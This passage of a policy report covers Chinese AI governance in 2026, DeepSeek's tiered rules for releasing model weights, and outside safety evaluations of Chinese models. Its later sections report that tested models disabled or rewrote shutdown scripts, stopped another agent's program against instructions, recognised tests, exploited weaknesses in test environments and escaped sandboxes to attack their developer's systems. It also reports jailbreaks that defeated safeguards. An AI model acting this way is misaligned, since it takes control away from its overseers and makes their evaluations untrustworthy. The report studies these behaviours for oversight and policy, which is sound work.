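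Fan presented this as a condition for deployment, so his argument would mean keeping a very capable model out of use if nobody knew how to constrain it reliably. That is close to the stopping rule missing from the AIIA pledge, though Fan did not endorse a pause.

### Why Beijing rejected a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would require cooperation with China. Two days later, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would harm global AI governance, according to *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026). The state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War" tactic. On the day Guo spoke, TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework, which contains its own warning about self-accelerating AI.

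The Chinese objection was mostly that American companies would stay ahead if every developer slowed down equally. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Amodei also wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and to continue export controls on advanced chips. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that Beijing sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and would not jeopardise it after years of narrowing the gap.

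In a related charge the day before Guo spoke, Chen warned that countries ahead in AI might cite national security to restrict technology, monopolise standards and build closed ecosystems, according to InternetUA's *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* (2026). Xi had also objected in July to stretching the idea of national security.

This is a fair criticism of Amodei's terms, because a country that is behind has little reason to accept a plan whose stated aims include keeping it behind. But it doesn't refute his argument about the danger, because a model that resists shutdown is just as dangerous even if the person warning about it has a commercial interest. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. The two do describe similar risks, but they disagree about what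 to do and who should decide.

Beijing turned down a proposal that Washington had not adopted either. Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" that same month. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### What Xi and Trump agreed

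In May 2026, the leaders of China and the U.S. agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Both governments told reporters that the leaders agreed at a summit in Washington in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

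Such a channel could help if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese bank. Without an explanation, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a state attack. But the channel works only after something has gone wrong, and only if the other side answers. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined a call on a military crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon.

Accounts of the next meeting, on November 19 in Shenzhen, differ. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It attributes this to Xi alone and does not report a joint agreement on AI.

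Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military AI.

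The leaders may have agreed on more than Xinhua reported, or Bessent may have treated Xi's general remark as a specific promise. Either way, an agreement on military decisions would give a company like DeepSeek no guidance on how to test a model or when to withhold its weights.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Remarks like this make it easier for people in Beijing to argue that American safety talk is about dominance.

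### How company leaders talk about the risk

Chinese executives say less in public about catastrophe than American executives do. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that worried American companies. According to Thorbecke, he suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", but acknowledged the need for balance.

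The problem with Xu's argument is that a company waiting until it feels the risk will have to build its safeguards after the dangerous model exists. The argument may also be out of date, given how the DeepSeek model behaved in Concordia AI's shutdown test.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, rarely speaks in public, but he co-authored a recent DeepSeek paper that calls the behaviour of agents potentially "untrustworthy". This is a technical warning about present systems, well short of a statement about extinction, but it does show that the head of a leading developer was willing to put his name to a paper describing a safety problem in his own field.

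Other leaders talk mostly about getting ahead. In June 2026, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model as strong as Mythos by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", jacquesthibs reports. In September, 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026).

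These ambitions are hard to reconcile with *Qiushi*'s warning, because self-improvement is the usual explanation of how an intelligence explosion would start. jacquesthibs's impression is that the companies expect human-level AI but do not take the prospect of far more capable systems very seriously, which may explain the conflict. If that is right, a developer could see self-training as a way to save engineers' time.

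Fang Binxing has proposed a compromise, though it has no official force. AI could improve itself but not approve its own upgrades. It could also make plans, use resources and call on tools, but not rewrite its final goals, keep expanding its resources by itself or widen its own permissions. Zhipu could pursue a self-training model under these four limits if its staff reviewed each new version, but the reviews would become less effective as the changes became faster and harder to understand.

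### Does official language change what companies do?

There is good evidence that what China's leaders say changes what official bodies write. TC260 published the first version of its framework two months after the 2024 plenum, and its emergency guide five months after the Politburo called for emergency response systems.

There is much less evidence about companies' own conduct, and it is mostly about timing. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 came a month after Xi's speech, and the safety changes at ByteDance and Moonshot were public by October. DeepSeek published its policy on releasing its strongest models less than three weeks after the *Qiushi* article, though it probably began work on the policy earlier. None of these companies has publicly cited Xi's remark or the article as its reason.

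The companies had other reasons to act. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos in April, which gave Zhipu an example of a staged release, and the Hugging Face break-in showed developers what an agent could do during a test. Companies may also have been preparing for new rules they expected. Official language may have given their safety staff more influence, but outsiders cannot separate its effect from these other influences.

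Meanwhile, the government rewards speed more concretely. The current Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main route to growth, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. The State Council has a target for the adoption of agents, but there is no equivalent target for keeping them under control. Managers can show officials how many users a popular agent has, but they have only Xi's statements to justify delaying one for safety.

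## DeepSeek's systemic risk policy of December 2026

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages systemic risk, its term for frontier AI risk. The summary includes conditions under which the company would keep the weights of its strongest models private. The AIIA pledge, which DeepSeek signed in 2024, contains nothing similar. The policy is an internal company framework, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), so DeepSeek can rewrite it and no regulator enforces it.

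DeepSeek still intends to publish weights. It argues that openness speeds up research, lets outsiders examine its models and lets users keep their data on their own machines (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). It also thinks that tools defenders can adapt help them by making them less dependent on any single closed system.

### Four risks and three questions

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation includes large-scale persuasion and deception, and loss of control includes models that copy or improve themselves. The red lines in version 2.0 of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's framework cover the same four areas, and ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek refers to those red lines. This is the best evidence so far that the framework has influenced a developer that did not help write it.

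In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask whether the model can do something harmful, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) distinguishes a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so from one that deceives them unprompted. For example, an AI sales assistant might be able to invent a convincing discount deadline, and evaluators would also want to know whether it does so when the truth would lose it a sale.

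Tendency matters most for loss of control and less when a criminal is using the model, because then the intention comes from the criminal. It is also the hardest of the three to measure, since a model that detects that it is being tested can behave well just during the test.

### Separate decisions for hosted models and weights

DeepSeek offers its models as a hosted service, through its website and API, and as downloadable weights. It assesses and approves each type of release separately, so a model may be available on the website but never released for download.

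Before it publishes any weights, DeepSeek tests the model in all four areas without the service's guardrails. A test of its V4 Pro model, which DeepSeek had commissioned the month before, had shown how much the guardrails can matter. But removing them leaves the model's safety training in place, and someone who downloads the weights can remove that too. Concordia AI and Zhipu recommend that developers retrain a copy to be as dangerous as possible and then test it. Neither ChinaTechNews nor 程 mentions such a step in DeepSeek's policy, and without it the tests could make a model look safer than it will be soon after its release.

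DeepSeek first checks and filters its training data, then gives the model safety training. Both safeguards remain in the model when someone downloads it, but only the effects of the filtering are hard to undo. The company also plans to rely on licences and terms of use that cover the harms it has identified. These will do little to stop criminals, and it is unclear how DeepSeek will reconcile them with the MIT licence it normally uses, which sets almost no conditions on how people use a model.

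After a release, DeepSeek will follow news and research about the model and take reports from the public. It can use what it learns to improve the hosted version or the next model, but it cannot fix copies people already have. It also promises to protect its systems against theft of model weights.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest models anyone can download and with the leading models that companies offer only through a controlled service. It uses this comparison to assign the model a tier in each risk area.

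| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier of hosted models | A red-line analysis, strict use of safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
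| L3 | At or above the frontier of hosted models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, an internal written record of that margin, and the ethics committee's approval |

A tie puts a model in the higher tier, so a model that equals the best open-weight model is in L2, and one that equals the best hosted model is in L3.

A single L3 result triggers the strictest rule, according to ChinaTechNews. So a model in L1 for cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control would still need a safety margin if it were in L3 for chemical and biological risks. DeepSeek does not use an overall ranking because a model that is average in most respects may still be unusually good at, say, chemistry.

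L2 and L3 both require a red-line analysis, in which the company judges how close the model's remaining risk comes to an outcome it considers unacceptable. If the analysis of an L2 model is inconclusive, the committee could still approve the model after weighing the evidence. DeepSeek cannot publish an L3 model's weights unless the analysis finds enough room below the red line. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes this requirement as documented evidence of a sufficient margin.

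If the company considers the remaining risk unacceptable, it does not go ahead with the release. It can then pause, use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The L3 rule may rarely apply at first. As long as DeepSeek's models trail the best closed ones by several months in cyber capability, as leading open-weight models did in July, they will mostly be in L1 or L2 for cyberattacks. If American companies slow down, DeepSeek could catch up more easily, and more of its models would then be in L3. 刘 reports that Anthropic has postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January to allow more time for safety work.

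### What a safety margin means

A safety margin is the gap between the red line and the risk that remains after all safeguards. Engineers use the same idea when they design a ten-person lift to hold many more people, because cables wear out and passengers sometimes overload it.

In a hypothetical case, the red line for an L3 model in the chemical and biological area is enabling an untrained person to produce a dangerous virus. DeepSeek's testers divide the work into eight difficult stages. In trials without guardrails, novices using the model complete two stages and fail at the third. The testers think a more patient group might complete two more. That leaves four stages between the model and the red line, which the committee might accept as a margin. If novices completed six stages and the testers were equally unsure, there would be no margin left, and DeepSeek would keep the weights private.

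Real cases will be less clear. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its analyses of safety margins, so outsiders who disagree with a decision will have little to check it against. 程 also lists measuring these margins among the problems that the whole industry still has to solve.

### How a model's tier can fall

The tiers are relative, so a model can move to a lower tier without becoming any safer. The numbers below are invented, as is the test of 100 simulated break-ins that stands in for the whole cyberattack assessment.

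| Month | Best open-weight model | DeepSeek's new model | Best hosted model | DeepSeek's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 55 | 62 | 80 | L2 |
| April, after a competitor publishes a stronger open model | 70 | 62 | 80 | L1 |

In March, the new model succeeds in 62 break-ins, seven more than any model that people can already download, so DeepSeek has to carry out a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval. In April, a competitor publishes the weights of a model that succeeds in 70. DeepSeek's model is as good at hacking as before, but it is now in L1, so the company can publish it after a standard assessment.

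L3 works the same way. A DeepSeek model that succeeded in 83 break-ins would be in L3 in March. If an American company then offered a hosted model that succeeded in 90, the DeepSeek model would drop to L2 and no longer need a recorded margin.

There is a sensible argument for this. In April, a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network would download the competitor's model. DeepSeek would hardly hinder him by keeping its weaker model private, but it would deprive the hospital's technicians of a tool they could run on their own computers. Relative tiers also mean that DeepSeek does its most careful work on the models that could increase the risk.

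A weaker model can still add risk, so the argument doesn't always hold. DeepSeek's model might run on a much cheaper machine than the competitor's, which would let criminals use it who couldn't afford to run the stronger one. It might also be worse at most break-ins but better at the kind that works against hospitals.

The larger objection is that developers can use each release to justify the next. By definition, an L1 model does not raise the highest level available for download, but an L2 model does, and once published it becomes the standard for everyone else's models. If the best open model went from 55 to 62, then to 70, 78 and 86, each developer could truthfully claim to have added only a little, but by the end anyone could download a better hacking tool than the best hosted model of March. The developer with the loosest rules also has the most influence, because the others can then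 release models they would not have released first.

DeepSeek has two partial defences against this. The first is the red-line analysis for L2 models. If the red line is a fixed outcome, such as an unskilled person successfully attacking a national power grid, it stays the same when competitors publish stronger models. The second is that DeepSeek's risk estimates must record severity, likelihood, uncertainty and its sources, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the danger. The cumulative contribution is meant to address this problem, but DeepSeek has not disclosed how large it would have to be to stop a release.

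L1 remains the weak point. If another company has already published a model that crosses a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model falls in L1 and needs no red-line analysis, even if it crosses the line too. The general rule against unacceptable risk might still stop the release, but only if someone at DeepSeek looked for the problem. DeepSeek could close this gap by analysing each new strongest open model and requiring a full review of all its own releases once such a model crosses a red line.

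### The ethics committee

DeepSeek disclosed in the policy that it had set up an AI science and technology ethics committee. The committee oversees the policy and must approve the release of weights for any model in L2 or L3. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The members come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary.

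The committee includes seven teams and may have only seven members, so the safety staff might have a single seat. The model and product teams, which have the most to gain from a launch, would together have two. DeepSeek separates the people who evaluate models from those who manage releases, which should make it harder for a product manager to influence a test, but that manager could still argue for the release in committee.

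DeepSeek has promised that every release of a general-purpose model will come with a model card, a document that describes the model's design, training data, uses and limits. Each card will confirm that the company evaluated the model under the policy, list the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and give the reasons for the release. Readers could therefore notice if DeepSeek skipped a risk area or gave no reasons, but they would find it much harder to spot a poor judgement about the safety margin.

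### What other Chinese companies have done

MiniMax launched its M4 model on the day DeepSeek published its policy. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens (pieces of text) at once, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). MiniMax calls M4 the most intelligent model it has trained.

According to MiniMax, its M4 model broke modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes with no publicly known weaknesses, and found and patched many serious flaws in widely used open-source code (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). It also combined several flaws to escape from a test environment, gain extra permissions on an outside machine and attack MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax strengthened its defences as a result.

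MiniMax responded by reducing some of M4's cyber abilities in the public version, and it will give a separate Cyber edition only to approved security research institutions in China. It will not publish the weights until its own staff and outside evaluators have tested the model's safety. The company hopes the testing will take only a few weeks, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*. The delay gives evaluators a chance to find problems while MiniMax can still act on them. Reducing the cyber abilities is a less certain protection, because people who download the weights may be able to restore those abilities with further training.

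Four other companies have also taken steps, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column.

| Company | Step | What it does about published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | An 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside evaluations of frontier risks | Gives the public information, but does not itself limit a release |
| Moonshot | Weaker cyber abilities in Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduces the danger, unless others retrain the model |
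| Zhipu | Security reviews and a staged release of GLM-5.3 | Delayed full publication |
| Alibaba | New guardrails for its latest flagship, with the more powerful version kept closed | Keeps the strongest weights private |

Thorbecke calls Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to publish independent evaluations of this kind. She contrasts these steps with an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, only 3.6% of which (about 31) came with a safety report from the developer.

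The evidence for these four cases is weaker than for MiniMax. Ma writes only that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have "reportedly" disclosed new restrictions. None of the four is known to have published a rule like DeepSeek's, which applies to models that don't exist yet. Alibaba may have kept its best model closed for safety, but that decision doesn't bind its future releases. It also still publishes weaker models, such as the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose release was among TechNode's headlines for December 4.

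### Why companies changed course

In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a report that DeepSeek had completed a frontier risk evaluation without publishing it. Experts said companies kept such work private because the authorities were watchful about AI's dangers and the companies did not want to damage market confidence. In December 2026, DeepSeek published its systemic risk policy on its website. None of the companies has fully explained the change, so the reasons below are partly inferred.

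Stronger models best explain the timing. MiniMax documented an attack on its own systems and then restricted the abilities that made it possible. The link is less direct at DeepSeek, which released its policy about a week after the results of a test it had commissioned. A company is unlikely to write such a policy in a week, so the test and the policy were probably parts of the same preparation. Strict rules for frontier models are also of little use to a company far behind the frontier, so DeepSeek's decision to write them suggests that it expects to reach it.

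Official pressure is also likely, though nobody has produced an instruction from a ministry. The ethics measures of April 2026 require companies to set up ethics committees, and DeepSeek may have set up its new committee partly to comply. The government has also announced plans for rules covering the whole life of an AI system. In October, Beijing proposed export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing could stop open models from being released abroad, though it is not doing so now. A developer that wants to keep publishing weights therefore has good reason to show that it can restrain itself.

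The government favours a compromise. Xi called for both openness and control in his July speech, and Tech Policy Press concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them. DeepSeek's tiers fit both demands, since they keep most models open and include a procedure for withholding the most dangerous ones. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a longer-term pattern in which the Party uses technology for growth when it feels weak and tightens control when it feels strong. That pattern fits 2026 reasonably well, but it cannot explain why DeepSeek published a detailed release policy and Alibaba did not.

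Foreign rules seem to have influenced the form of the policy more than the decision to write one. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term, and the EU also asks providers of general-purpose models to document much of what DeepSeek will put in its model cards, such as architecture, licence, distribution channels and training data. A sample framework from METR, the American evaluator, uses the same term, and its section on "similarly safe or safer models" contains an idea close to L1. But DeepSeek has not said it wrote the policy to comply with European law. According to ChinaTechNews, a European company that wants to use a downloaded model in a high-risk product may still have to test it independently.

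American companies also gave DeepSeek an example to follow. According to 程, OpenAI and Anthropic announced on December 1 that they would slow down to work on security and alignment. Their announcements may have made it easier for a Chinese company to publish restrictions without looking weak, although DeepSeek must have begun drafting before then.

Finally, companies can make money by holding back weights. When a model is available for download, other businesses can host it and compete with its developer on price. While M4's weights remain private, customers have to buy access from MiniMax. L3 would cover DeepSeek's most valuable models as well as its most dangerous ones, so DeepSeek could profit from interpreting the safety margin strictly. 刘 worries, conversely, that companies will drop their safety rules when these conflict with commercial interests.

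There is no direct evidence that money motivated DeepSeek, and its promise to keep publishing weights counts against the idea. Its own tiers will eventually provide a test. If DeepSeek keeps an L3 model private and a competitor later publishes a stronger one, the model falls to L1, where DeepSeek's rules would let it release the weights, and most of the safety case for withholding them disappears. If DeepSeek then publishes the weights, it probably held them back for safety. If it keeps them private and continues to sell access, commercial interest becomes the better explanation.

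## What safety tests of Chinese models have found

Some Chinese models have become safer in ordinary use, at least when used through a hosted service. But attackers can bypass many of the safeguards, and some models still interfere with their own shutdown. The most detailed public evidence concerns DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Concordia AI tested V4 Pro 0813, the version DeepSeek released on August 13, 2026.

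### An evaluation that DeepSeek paid for

DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation but had no part in designing the tests, running them or interpreting the results, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome.

These are good terms, though Concordia AI may still want DeepSeek to hire it again. It also has a tie to Zhipu, a DeepSeek competitor whose GLM 5.3 was one of the models the evaluation compared with DeepSeek's. Tse and colleagues list three of the evaluation's five authors as contributors to the open-weight framework written with Zhipu. The results don't obviously favour either company, but a tester without such ties would be more convincing.

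The other comparison models were Moonshot's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0424, released in April. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations in the 84-page report. Sixteen measured what the model can do, 13 how it tends to behave, and seven how well its safeguards withstand attack.

| Area | What Concordia AI found | Limits and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
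| Cyber offence | The model helps users find and exploit software flaws | It cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biological risks | It beats human baselines on some tests and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and reading DNA and protein sequences | The tests do not show that it could help with every stage of making a weapon |
| Chemical risks | It knows a lot of chemistry | It trails the strongest models in advanced reasoning and knowledge of hazardous compounds |
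| Harmful manipulation | Its attempts at covert manipulation are easier to spot than its predecessor's | It avoids persuasion on harmful topics more than before, but clearly less than the other models |
| Loss of control | It has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long | It rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them |

In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and the best open-weight models. That would probably put it in L1, the lowest of DeepSeek's three tiers. But Concordia AI warns that a less capable model is not necessarily safer to deploy. A model that is mediocre at hacking but helps everyone who asks could do more damage than an excellent one that reliably refuses criminals.

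### With and without guardrails

Concordia AI also attacked the model's safeguards with adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker changes tactics when the model refuses. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points and helped most with biological risks.

In an invented example, a model might score 90 for safety when people make harmful requests openly and 40 when they use jailbreaks. Guardrails that added 30 points would raise the jailbreak score to 70. The service would be much safer than the unguarded model, but a determined attacker would still succeed fairly often.

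With its guardrails on, V4 Pro 0813 was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models, but it broke safety rules much more often without them. Two companies can therefore offer the same weights with very different levels of protection. A hospital that runs the model on its own servers to keep patient records private would have to build its own guardrails, and its technicians may not know this.

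Even the results without guardrails may make downloaded copies look safer than they are, because Concordia AI tested the model through an API with its safety training intact. Its main findings include no test of a retrained copy, although the framework it developed with Zhipu recommends one.

After an earlier stress test, the American research group FAR.AI called V4 Pro's safeguards brittle in high-risk areas, according to Stan's (2026) *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

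DeepSeek nevertheless made the model much safer between the April and August versions, so at least some of the remaining problems may also be fixable.

### When a model recognises a test

Concordia AI checked test records for signs that the model had detected that it was being evaluated. It often found such signs in two well-known tests: Agentic-Misalignment, for harmful behaviour by agents, and Shutdown-Resistance, for attempts to avoid shutdown. It therefore advises caution with the results of both tests.

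A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, in which case 40% underestimates how often it would rewrite a shutdown script in real use. It might instead treat the shutdown as part of a puzzle and ignore a limit that it would respect in a real company's system, which would make 40% too high.

Test awareness can also make a new version look safer than it is. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it notices a test and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. If the old version notices 20% of tests, it misbehaves in 40% of all tests. If the new version notices 60%, it misbehaves in 20%. The measured rate of misbehavior has halved, although both versions would misbehave equally often in real use.

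Knowing that it is being tested matters less when a model's ability is measured. This knowledge alone cannot help a model find a difficult software flaw, although the model could hide its ability by failing on purpose. In these tests, Concordia AI looked for models that cheat to raise their scores. V4 Pro 0813 sometimes searched directly for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment. Few of these attempts produced an exact shortcut, but the behavior is concerning in an agent with access to real systems.

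### A test that DeepSeek did not pay for

A month earlier, the Beijing-based group Fangcun AI had run 34 evaluations of how a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, behaved as an agent. Fangcun used the public API and took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

After a warning that shutdown was imminent, V4.1 Flash disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. In another test, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone.

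The 39% is close to Concordia AI's 40%, but the models and tests were different, so the match may be a coincidence. The fall to 2% is more informative because it suggests that the model mostly put its task ahead of a shutdown that nobody had told it to accept. Fangcun's researchers similarly blamed its "drive to finish the job". A developer can reduce this behaviour with a clear instruction, but even a 2% chance of an agent disabling its off switch would be a problem for a company that runs thousands of them.

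Fangcun also found improvements over earlier V4 models, including in scenarios involving blackmail or dangerous tools. Like Concordia AI, it warned that the model often appeared to recognise the tests.

### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and repeats the tests as new models come out. A single evaluation cannot show whether models in general are becoming safer. The platform covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, but not manipulation.

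In each area, a model receives a capability score for what it can do and a safety score for how well it refuses harmful requests or otherwise behaves safely. A risk index combines the two scores, so a model that becomes better at hacking needs better safeguards to keep its index from rising.

The platform's first report covered the third quarter of 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that the highest risk index on record had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models were much more capable than other models but about as safe, which helps explain the rise.

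Chinese developers did not all follow the same path.

| Models | Trend in the risk index over the year to late 2025 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, MiniMax | Rose early, then fell, in cyber offence, biological and chemical risks |
| Tencent's Hunyuan | Rose steeply in biological risks |
| OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude | Stayed low in all four areas |
| xAI's Grok | Rose sharply in loss of control |

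Models from many countries had weak safeguards. In one biological test, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful requests, while 35% refused fewer than 20%. Another test used 31 jailbreak methods, and only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones except in biology, where they did notably worse.

Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that, by the first quarter of that year, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety related to loss of control had stagnated. DeepSeek's recent models fit this pattern fairly well, since they have better safeguards than before but still interfere with shutdown. The difference makes sense because it is easier to train a model to refuse a known type of request than to anticipate everything an agent might do to finish a task.

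Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, 2026, and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold. Some of that increase may come from new tests or a new way of scoring, so it does not show that the chance of a catastrophe rose severalfold. Because the figure applies to frontier models in general, it is also not evidence that Chinese models became more dangerous than American ones.

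### Tests by foreign governments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tests Chinese models. *Red Lines*, an American policy report, states that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. The figure appears to come from CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, so it describes models older than DeepSeek's V4.

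In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested the first version of V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are more than ten times V4 Pro's. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve more than 90% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

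CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied about two. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. V4 Pro did well on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected but less well on others, including some non-public ones that no developer could have prepared for. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of the hacking challenges, and GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

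As an American agency, CAISI has an obvious interest in finding that American models are ahead. It reduced this problem by committing to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. But it measured only ability and cost, so its finding that the model is eight months behind doesn't show whether the model has good safeguards.

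In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills and its safeguards. In the first test, models had to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, which the best models achieved in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

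The second test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

CAISI (2026) takes that one success as evidence that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and was built with a route through it, so a well-protected company would be much harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of its attempts, whereas the testers had to switch off protections on the American models to measure their full abilities.

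CAISI released these results on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. A foreign government thus warned the public about a Chinese model, and no Chinese body is known to have given the same warning. CAICT has also found high risks in Chinese models, but it mostly reports them without naming the models, according to ChinAI.

According to Insurance Journal (2026), in August 2026 Kimi K3 also got past the limits of a test environment made by the UK's AI Security Institute. The American company Frontier Security ran the test independently, using the institute's free software.

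### What Chinese developers publish

Tencent appears to be the only major Chinese developer that has published results from broad frontier-risk tests with a new model. Stan reports that two outside firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, tested Tencent's Hy4 model before its release. Tencent (2026) said at the launch on November 4 that the weights and the system cards, which describe a model and its risks, would follow within days.

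Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to "defensive" content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). This may not stop the model from helping attackers, because knowing how to repair a flaw often includes knowing how to exploit it.

DeepSeek and MiniMax have published some safety test results. DeepSeek's evaluation was thorough, but it came out about 15 weeks after the model, too late to inform anyone who had already built a product on it. MiniMax described what M4 did in cyber tests, but in early December it still hadn't finished safety testing for the release of the weights. DeepSeek has promised model cards, which should make publishing such results routine for its releases.

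Most other developers have published much less. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek an F for risk assessment. The seven reviewers worked largely from public documents and a survey, which Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would get a poor grade. DeepSeek had reportedly done an unpublished evaluation in 2025, so its F may partly reflect secrecy, though customers and regulators abroad cannot rely on tests they have never seen.

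### Did policy make the models safer?

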